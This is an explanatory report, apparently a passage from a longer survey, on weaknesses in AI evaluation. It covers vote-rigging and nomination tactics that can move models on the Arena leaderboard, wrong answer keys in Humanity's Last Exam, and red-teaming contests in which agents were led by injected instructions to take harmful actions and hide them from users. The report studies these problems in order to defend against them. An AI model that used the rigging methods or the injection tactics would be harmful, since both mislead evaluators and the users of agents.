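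Zhao and colleagues suggest checking each user's votes together instead of one at a time, since people tend to agree more about which models are better overall than about individual answers. This could work for frequent voters, but Arena's early users cast only 2.7 votes each on average, too few to show how someone ranks the models.

### The Borda count and votes on other models

An adversary can change a model's rank without voting on that model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) explains this by comparing the Bradley–Terry model with the Borda count, an election rule with well-known weaknesses. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins, so the result depends on how often voters ranked each candidate above its rivals.

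The Bradley–Terry model works similarly. It assigns scores so that each AI model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models meets equally often, the model with the most wins gets the highest score, as in a Borda count. If some pairs meet more often, the scores are adjusted for the strength of each model's opponents, which is estimated partly from their battles against other models.

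Suppose voters cast 100 decisive votes on each pairing of models A, B and C. B beats A by 55 to 45, A beats C by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 64 to 36. B has the most wins and leads A by about 10 Arena points. The table shows three ways to put A ahead.

| Change to the data | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 119 | 66 |
| Reverse ten of B's wins over C | 115 | 109 | 76 |
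| Add an identical copy of C | 185 | 183 | 116 |
| Add 100 battles per pair on prompts that suit A | 235 | 209 | 156 |

The second row is an example of strategic voting. The dishonest votes are all in comparisons between B and C, but they put A about 14 points ahead. Visitors still prefer B to A by 55 to 45 when they compare the two directly.

The third row is an example of strategic nomination, which means entering a model to help another one. It doesn't require any visitor to vote dishonestly. A beats C by more than B does, so each copy of C adds more to A's total than to B's. The copy splits its battles with C evenly and has 116 wins of its own.

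Strategic prompting, in the last row, means choosing questions that suit a particular model. Here, A wins 60 of the 100 new battles against each rival, while B and C split theirs evenly. These votes are honest too, but the mix of questions now favours A.

A model's rank depends partly on which other models are included, even without vote manipulation. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places, and the top ten changed. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding a family of models, such as Claude, could move another model by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these moves but not all, so the choice of opponents has its own effect. This problem arises whenever Arena adds or retires a model.

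### How far a ranking can move

Fleisig and colleagues tested all three methods on about 100,000 stored Arena votes covering 55 models. For ethical reasons, they did not try to change the live leaderboard.

| Method | Amount added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, recalculating the scores for each vote | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting with a simpler rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
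| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to ten copies of one model, with their battles | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting combined | Both of the above | 45 places |

The limit of 10,000 votes is about 10% of the dataset. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes. Prompting had some effect with as few as 500 battles.

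Most models rose much less than the maximum. The best choice of copies moved the average model by 2.7 places, and only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places with the combined method. Models just below a cluster of similarly scored models were generally the easiest to move by voting or nomination, because a small gain in score takes them past several others.

The 45-place rise also required a large change to the data. The average model in the dataset took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies of such a model would add about 36,000 battles, more than a third of the original total. On the live site, Arena would have to accept the copies and visitors would have to vote in those extra battles.

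Fleisig and colleagues resampled their data to between a quarter and twice its original size, and found that the number of votes needed for a given rise in the rankings grew roughly in proportion to the total. If that pattern continued to the 7.9 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard of August 2026, a rise that took 2% of the total would require about 158,000 votes, and one that took 10% would require about 790,000. However, that leaderboard is about 80 times the size of their dataset, far outside the range they tested.

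A new model's score is much easier to manipulate than these totals suggest because the model has few votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes when it led the November 2026 table. If a model had won half of that many votes against equally strong opponents, adding 140 fake wins would raise its score by about 11 points, the gap between third and tenth place in that table.

Strategic voting also requires the adversary to know which models are answering. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with Arena's developers, reports that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. Using other methods, Fleisig and colleagues guessed correctly more than 80% of the time for most open models but only 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI's models, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their main results assume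 that identification succeeds, though nomination and prompting don't require it.

An adversary who votes only when a chosen model appears must also submit prompts in many battles without that model. In the simulations for the study with Arena's developers, raising the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, and finding enough battles with that model took about 45,000 prompts. For the fifth-placed model, the figures were 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts. Limiting the number of prompts per user would therefore make this kind of attack much slower.

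Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a given model appeared in only about 1% of Arena's battles, because the site had more than 190 models. An attacker who voted only when the target model appeared could therefore use few battles. They used 1.7 million stored votes to simulate an adversary who also voted strategically in the other battles, and found that a few hundred votes were enough to raise some models' ranks.

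### Defences against false votes

Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and software to detect malicious users before its developers worked on the 2025 study. The study says Arena was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs. The researchers concluded from a cost model that these defences make an attack substantially more expensive, but the model doesn't show that they prevent one. The researchers had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues reported theirs in September.

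Arena's bot protection failed a small live test on 13 October 2024. Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the site, collect the answers and vote, and the site accepted the votes. They voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the ranking. A test with 100 neutral votes can't show whether Arena would have noticed thousands that favoured one model.

Rate limits have a similar weakness. The 2024 and 2025 papers describe a daily limit on votes from each network address, which an adversary could avoid by changing addresses. According to Arena's FAQ, one person may now cast any number of votes, so the daily limit may no longer apply. Requiring logins would make it harder for one person to pose as many, but it would also put off casual visitors, which matters to a site that wants a broad public to vote.

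Arena's anomaly detection compares a user's votes with those of earlier users. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also looking for people whose votes nearly always help the same model, even in battles that don't include it. An honest voter's choices in those battles should help the model about as often as they hurt it. This check needs a long record for each user, and it would be less effective against a group that divided the false votes among its members or mixed them with honest ones. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend that sites stop people from viewing many battles without voting, since an adversary gains by skipping battles that don't help.

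None of these checks would catch strategic nomination, because the visitors' votes are genuine. The simplest defence is to limit how many similar models anyone can submit at once. Arena's policy of late October 2026 set no fixed limit on private variants. Hays and colleagues propose that companies rank their own models in advance, but this doesn't address a company that enters a weak model to hurt a rival.

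Honest votes on carefully chosen prompts are even harder to police. A site could look for sudden clusters of prompts in one language, but an adversary could choose prompts by another trait, such as creativity or mathematics. Fleisig and colleagues got rises of up to 14 places when they grouped prompts by such traits. Sudden clusters can also be innocent, so removing them might exclude real users.

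### Other ranking rules

A site can also make its ranking less sensitive to false votes by changing how it calculates or reports the results. Arena already does this to some extent by publishing a range of possible ranks for each model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared two standards for saying that one model had overtaken another. One required only a higher score, and the stricter one also required that the two models' confidence intervals not overlap. Meeting the stricter standard took 13 times as many changed votes on average. The rankings could still be manipulated, because confidence intervals account for random error but not for votes picked for their effect.

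Fleisig and colleagues tested a change to the scoring based on the harmonic Borda count. In an election, this method gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. A candidate gains little from moving up among a voter's least favourite options, so adding weak candidates has less effect. To adapt the method to models, the researchers first ranked the models by head-to-head results and then gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models.

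Elections in two Pacific island states offer some evidence that the harmonic version of the Borda count is harder to manipulate than the ordinary one. Kiribati uses the ordinary version in some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Research cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that politicians used strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but with much less success in Nauru.

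The results for AI models were mixed. The best version combined 75% harmonic weights with 25% ordinary ones. It cut the largest rise from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8 and left about 97% of pairs of models in their original order. But the average model's largest possible rise grew from 2.74 places to 2.81, and with fully harmonic weights it grew to 4.39. The new rule therefore prevents some extreme cases without making manipulation harder in general. It also gives a vote for a low-ranked model less weight than a vote for a leader, which some visitors might consider unfair.

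To counter strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Extra prompts in Hungarian would then affect only the Hungarian part of the score. But if Hungarian had 20 battles and English had 60,000, a few false votes in Hungarian could change the overall score as much as thousands in English. A site would therefore have to set a minimum size for each group or give small groups less weight. The researchers also describe a formula in which similar prompts count for less and less as they accumulate, but they present it as theoretical and report no test of it.

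### Whether anyone has rigged Arena

These studies show that manipulation is possible, but none documents a large-scale attempt to rig Arena's live leaderboard. In a note included in the January 2025 study, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the rankings.

That statement is only as reliable as Arena's ability to detect manipulation. A crude attack, such as thousands of votes for one model from a few addresses, would probably leave clear traces, but strategic prompting might leave none. A company's supporters who ask questions in the language its model handles best look much like ordinary new visitors. The rise in Russian prompts on Arena, for example, could have helped models that are good at Russian, whether or not anyone planned it.

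## Humanity's Last Exam: questions written by volunteers for prizes

Humanity's Last Exam grades models against an answer key supplied by the people who wrote the questions. Its scores aren't exposed to false votes, but they do depend on the key being right. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025 because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. Of its 2,500 public questions, 41% are in mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to classical ballet. About three-quarters ask for a short exact answer, and the others are multiple choice. An AI model, o3-mini, compares each response with the key.

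*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, but the listed affiliations also include a high school and a beekeeping consultancy. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

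### How the filter selects wrong answers

Contributors had to try each question on current models before submitting it. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

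Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews before the organisers and a trained group of reviewers chose the final set. The estimated time in the guidelines was three to five minutes per review. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

The model test treats a wrong answer key as a sign of difficulty. If the contributor has the wrong answer and a model has the right one, the software records a failure by the model and the question goes on to review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key, and the models "fail" all 50. If they also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, another 190 pass. The accepted questions then number 240, of which 50, or about 21%, have a wrong key. In general,

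share of accepted questions with a wrong key = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of submissions with a wrong key and f is the share of sound questions that the models fail. Better models make the problem worse. If they failed only 5% of the sound questions, 51% of the accepted ones would have a wrong key.

The example slightly exaggerates, because a model can match a wrong key by guessing or by making the contributor's own mistake, and reviewers catch some errors. But the real filter was about as strict, with roughly 19% of attempts passing. If every attempt with a wrong key passed and reviewers later rejected faulty and sound questions equally often, wrong keys in less than 3% of attempts would be enough to produce a 15% error rate in the finished exam. This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier questions.

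The filter, which kept questions that models failed, also favored badly written ones. The guidelines told reviewers that models often get a question right once someone fixes its mathematical formatting, so models must have failed some questions because they were hard to read. Like the prize contests for breaking models, the exam rewarded people for making a model fail. A contributor who kept rewording a question until the models failed could have made it harder or merely ambiguous, and the filter would have accepted either version.

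### FutureHouse's audit and the reply

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used its agent Crow and independent specialists to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a slightly lower figure for contradicted answers and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The audit also advertises FutureHouse's agent, which is a reason to want another group to check the results.

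The exam team had run its own checks, using reviewers from leading American research universities and letting contributors defend their answers. After a first round on 300 questions, the team removed or revised questions with similar faults and drew a second sample, from which it estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the public questions. Phan and colleagues report that the second sample had 300 questions, while *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports 200. The margin of error is therefore 4 or 5 percentage points, depending on which size is correct.

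In response to FutureHouse, the team also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers per question and a rebuttal from the contributor. It found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When the team counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts it takes to overturn an answer. Phan and colleagues defend their stricter standard with cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. However, the contributors who defended their answers had a prize or a place on the paper at stake.

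The two groups also disagree about what counts as evidence. FutureHouse checked answers against published research, but the exam team had deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to check. For some multiple-choice questions, the team wanted only the most plausible option, and it complained that outside reviewers had looked for one that was correct in its own right. An exam taker could make the same mistake, since Phan and colleagues had promised questions with unambiguous answers.

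### Alibaba's corrected version

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models they also tested on the exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and written solution. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, which showed where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts made the final decision. Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections to faulty questions that seemed repairable.

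| Audit | Questions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% contradicted by published research |
| Exam team, all subjects | 200 or 300 in the final round | 15.4% disputed |
| Exam team, biology, chemistry and health | Number not given | About 18% disputed, or 25% counting any single objection |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 approved, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

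Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the written solution, which is not used in scoring, so the last row does not mean that three-quarters of the keys were wrong. The researchers repaired questions only in mathematics and the main sciences, where they thought specialists could settle the answer, so "uncertain" often reflects the limits of the researchers' own expertise.

The test scores allow a better estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 percentage points on the text questions whose wording or key Zhai and colleagues had changed, and 7.8 points on all the text questions. The changed questions must therefore make up about 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the total. Most of the other models' results give the same figure. Some of the changes only fixed formatting or wording, so the researchers considered the key wrong in fewer than 26% of the text questions, though the uncertain questions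 may include more wrong keys.

The corrections by Zhai and colleagues are also open to argument. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second determines how much of it to keep. The contributor asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both models were the same. The official answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, since in theory identical models give the same results. An engineer who had run such a system might prefer the original answer, which reflects the sort of practical knowledge the exam team wanted to include.

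### What the scores mean

At launch, o1 scored 8.0% on the exam. The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, gives GPT-5 a score of 25.3%. In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues reported these results on the text questions, averaged over five attempts:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
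| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections hardly changed the ranking, and Alibaba's model did not gain more than the others. But some gaps shrank, such as Gemini's lead over DeepSeek, which fell from 15.5 points to 11.8.

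For the weaker models, the repaired questions were much easier than the rest of the exam. If 26% of the questions changed, Grok must have scored about 24% on the unchanged ones, compared with 43% on the repaired ones. This result is expected under the selection argument, because a question that models failed only because its key was wrong may never have been difficult. But Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to suggest repairs, so some new keys may favour the answers that models tend to give. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong keys.

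Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can legitimately score. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%, or anywhere from 80% to 90% given the margin of error. A model that scored 82% might have answered every sound question correctly, or it might have missed 200 of them. Wrong keys lower a score at GPT-5's level by only a few points, but near the top they would make it impossible to tell whether a lost point was due to the model's answer or the key.

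A score well above the limit would be suspicious, because the model would have to match many wrong answers in the key. It would most likely have seen the public answers in training. The usual scores come from the 2,500 public questions, although an article from Texas A&M (2026) said that most of the questions are hidden to keep models from learning the answers this way. The organisers keep a separate private set that could expose memorisation, but Scale AI said on its page for the exam that it was not reporting any scores from that set.

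The exam team also reported that the models were overconfident. It asked each model to state its confidence in every answer and compared this with how often the model was right. Most models had an error above 70, where 0 is perfect. But a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions but only from 45 to 36 across all the text questions, so wrong keys explain part of the overconfidence but not most of it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the exam's main score does nothing to discourage overconfidence, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

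### Difficulty for models and expert knowledge

The questions had to be hard for a few models available in 2024, but Phan and colleagues warned that a question might stump models "without testing advanced knowledge". They relied on human reviewers to remove such questions. However, the guidelines allowed questions below graduate level if the models got them wrong, as well as trivia, riddles and chess problems. In the first round of review, a score of 3 out of 5 meant that a question was challenging enough but did not need graduate-level knowledge. The second-round instructions described questions that usually scored 3 as good enough to include.

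Many questions require specialised training. One asks which consonants close the syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, according to recent research on its medieval pronunciation. Another asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An expert on birds might have to look this up, and a model could learn the number without understanding anything else about bird anatomy. A correct answer from a model is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than the same answer from a person who has learned the subject as a whole.

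The low scores at launch are also weak evidence of a gap between models and people. The organisers had chosen questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 got wrong, so those models were bound to do badly. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design but still describe them as showing a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". They report no human scores on the exam. A mathematician would presumably fail most of the questions on ballet and Hebrew, so a fairer comparison would give specialists the questions in their own fields, without the answer key, and report their scores.

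The exam team's claims about high scores are more modest than the exam's name. The team says a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not the ability to do research independently. Even the claim of expert-level performance needs a comparison with specialists, which is missing. The 2025 paper called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", while the *Nature* version calls it "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" and leaves "Humanity's Last Exam" out of its title. A contributor described the new title as more generic in Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity’s Last Exam in Nature*.

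## DEF CON and Gray Swan: what public red-teaming contests measure

Like Humanity's Last Exam, red-teaming contests reward people for making models fail. The attack success rate depends partly on who took part, what earned them points and how long they kept trying, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### The DEF CON event of 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON 31 convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House backed the event. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), by a White House science official, described it as the first public assessment of its kind.

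According to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Contestants had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could, in random order. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models. Contestants submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded, and judges decided whether it earned points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

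Some challenges concerned security, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In others, contestants had to get the model to make an arithmetic mistake, claim that some groups of people are worth less than others, or give false information about the rights of US citizens. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides on the first results, lists 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. By these counts, judges accepted 42% of submissions, but the slides give 45%, which would fit if the judges had graded only about 5,950 of them. Either way, the judges rejected more than half of the claimed successes.

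The organisers' later report did not rank the eight models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary, explains that the data did not show which developer had made each model and that the systems were not equivalent, since some were research models with little safety training and others had extra safety filters.

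### Gray Swan's contests for AI agents

Gray Swan runs its contests on its own website. It reported 631 contestants and 100,000 attempts in its first contest, in autumn 2024. It held a much larger one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. That contest targeted AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, for example to look up a patient's file or buy a product.

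*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, describes 44 simulated scenarios. In each, contestants had to make the agent break its rules in a specific way. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models whose names were hidden. An automated judge assessed the attacks, and experts from the institute handled appeals.

Gray Swan (2025) awarded $171,800 to 161 people, with prizes for the most breaks (successful attacks), for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, and for beginners' first successes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among those attacked, contributed to the prizes and received the attack data in return.

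Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved about 62,000 violations, breaking every model in every scenario. The attack success rate ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The research paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, although 62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.5%. The paper's rate is per user session, whereas Gray Swan divided the violations by all chats.

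Gray Swan held a three-week successor in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

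| | DEF CON 31 | Agent contest | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2023 | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Contestants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Time allowed | 50 minutes per session | A month | Three weeks |
| Models | From 8 developers | 22 | 13 |
| Tasks | 21 | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | Three graphics cards | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | About 1.8 million chats | 271,588 chats |
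| Confirmed violations | 2,702 | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Violations per attempt | 15% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The last row doesn't show that models became safer after 2023, because getting a chatbot to make an arithmetic mistake is a different task from getting an agent to leak medical records. The success rate also depends on the denominator. In the successor contest, contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. They succeeded in 3.2% of chats but in 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted.

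Gray Swan has repeated the successor contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the developer that published the report, is co-sponsoring a new three-week public contest with large prizes.

### Why people take part

The most detailed evidence on motives predates all of these contests. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had been trying to make language models misbehave. Most did it in their own time, for fun. Many worried about the harm such models could do, and many mentioned the recognition they got for sharing good examples online. A few were paid professionals, and others hoped to become professionals, including one who said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

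The researchers approached people who were prominent in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, so the sample probably overrepresents people who enjoy an audience. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, so the answers provide little evidence about the appeal of prize money. But some DEF CON contestants gave similar reasons. The winner, Cody Ho, told the organisers that the contest was "just really fun" and that learning how attacks work was important. Alex Gray, who came second, also mentioned learning new techniques. Michigan Public (2023) reported on a community college student who had gone to the convention specifically for the AI contest.

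Gray Swan's advertising puts more emphasis on money and careers. Its front page reads "Break AI. Win Prizes. Get Discovered." In June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) announced weekly practice challenges as "The Fastest Path to AI Red Teaming Careers" and reported that it had hired more than ten contestants as contractors. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* presents the weekly challenges as training for the prize contests and as a record to show employers. In it, McDermott quotes a community member who wants the company's credentials because employers recognise them.

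The website also ranks its users, and Gray Swan offers them points they can exchange for prizes. The 2025 call for contestants, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, advertised rewards for speed and quantity, and offered people who invited friends a better chance of winning a laptop. The ten best contestants also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. These incentives show what the organisers thought would attract people, which may differ from why people took part.

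More than nine in ten contestants in the 2025 agent contest won no cash. The top ten earned between $2,600 and $9,300 each, for a total of about $53,700, or 31% of the prize money. For most contestants, practice, rank or the hope of a job was therefore probably worth more than the expected winnings.

The attack success rate in a contest depends partly on how many of the attempts come from beginners. Suppose experienced contestants succeed in 10% of their attempts on a model and beginners in 1%. If each group makes half the attempts, the attack success rate is 5.5%. If beginners make 90% of the attempts, the rate for the same model is 1.9%. A contest that attracts more beginners may therefore make its models look safer.

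Practice can have the opposite effect, because contestants improve during the contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 agent contest late, after contestants had spent weeks finding out what worked on other models. This may have inflated the 2.5% success rate of attacks on it, according to the research paper. Nobody has measured how much learning contributed to either contest's results.

### Where contestants spend their effort

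At DEF CON, contestants spread their effort unevenly. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the challenge on inconsistent treatment of minority groups drew 191. An even split would have given each challenge about 832. The challenges appeared in random order, so their position on the screen can't explain the difference.

A likely explanation is that people chose tasks with quick points. The instructions for four challenges (on citizens' rights, defamation, economics and political history) required false information that judges could check on Wikipedia, which takes time to produce in a 50-minute session. Those four drew 2,119 conversations, an average of 530 each, compared with 903 each for the other seventeen. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The slides don't list the points for each challenge, and a difficult challenge might also have drawn many conversations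 because people kept starting again.

The same pattern can leave serious harms underexplored. The arithmetic challenge attracted six times as many conversations as the one on citizens' rights, although false information about voting or criminal defence could do far more damage than an arithmetic error. The DEF CON organisers thought data on this scale was better suited to finding systemic harms than unlikely ones.

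In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, contestants spent more effort on the harder models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest to break, received 118,905 chats, while Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest, received 57,382. The main ranking counted unique breaks, so contestants apparently gained nothing there by breaking the same model in the same scenario twice. Once they had broken the easier models in every scenario, they could add to their score only by breaking the harder ones. The top five contestants tied at 924 breaks, and Gray Swan separated them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every eligible model in every scenario.

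The successor contest showed the opposite pattern. Contestants made about 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate, and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest. Measured effort was uneven in both contests, but the role of the prizes is an inference, because neither contest's organizers tried different prize rules on comparable groups.

The 2025 ranking also ignored how serious a violation was. Selling a gun to a 14-year-old and doing all of a pupil's homework each counted as one break. The organisers' list of scenarios ensured that contestants tested some serious harms, but nobody earned points for discovering a danger that was not on the list. Contestants probably overlooked such dangers, though there is no way to count how many.

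DEF CON's organisers changed their approach in 2024, so that contestants looked for broader flaws instead of collecting one-off prompts that made a model misbehave. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, describes the new event as less flashy and more procedural. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports on an open model called OLMo, each documenting behaviour that went against the model's stated purpose. The organisers paid out $7,400. Paying for a documented flaw gives contestants less reason to repeat an easy success, but it also produces far fewer results.

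### Reused attacks and the busiest contestants

The successor contest's count of 8,648 successes overstates the number of separate weaknesses, because many attacks can be variations of one another. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successes for groups of nearly identical attacks. The largest group contained 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one contestant. The researchers had removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, but slightly altered copies still counted separately.

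In one similar case from the 2025 agent contest, an attack worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, with only the inserted request changed each time. A developer who counted every success separately would overestimate the number of problems to fix, but an attack that works so widely is more important than a single success suggests.

Researchers measured the reuse of attacks directly, but it is less certain that prizes caused it. Paying for each new combination of model and scenario gives contestants a reason to try the same attack on every one. But the people Inie and colleagues interviewed also borrowed and adapted each other's prompts without prizes, so some reuse would happen in any contest.

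A few people also produce a disproportionate share of the results. In the successor contest, the 50 most active contestants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. In the 2025 agent contest, the top ten found 8,955 unique breaks, at least 14% of the total. At DEF CON, the three winners produced only 2% of accepted submissions, probably because the short sessions left less time to keep trying.

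Dziemian and colleagues attribute much of this influence to skill. Persistence seems to have mattered at least as much, because in their data the top 50 contestants account for about 88% of attempts as well as successes. If the same 50 people led both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. But persistent contestants may also have tried harder scenarios, in which case an average success rate would indicate above-average skill.

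This concentration makes the published margins of error too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues give an attack success rate of 4.82% for scenarios in which the agent used ordinary software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval would be appropriate if every attempt were independent, but one person's attempts resemble each other, and a different group of 50 frequent contestants could produce a noticeably different rate.

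### From one attempt to many

An attack success rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of failing 100 times in a row, and so about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest rates in the successor.

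| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

On average, contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini. This difference is large for someone who tries ten times but almost irrelevant for someone who tries a thousand times. The extra effort would deter a casual attacker and give a company more time to notice a persistent one.

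Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. Suppose half of all attackers have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker has only a 43% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Attackers who improve as they go, however, will do better than the formula predicts.

The 2025 paper also tested the effect of repetition, using 4,700 attacks selected from those that succeeded in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten. Because these attacks had already worked at least once, an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts, though someone who copied a published attack might need very few.

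Some organisers directly report how much effort attacks took. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), on a contest held by the Singapore government, compares attacks in English and Khmer. In its example, the English attack took 1.09 hours to succeed and the Khmer one succeeded immediately, a difference that a simple count of successes would miss.

### Attack success and risk

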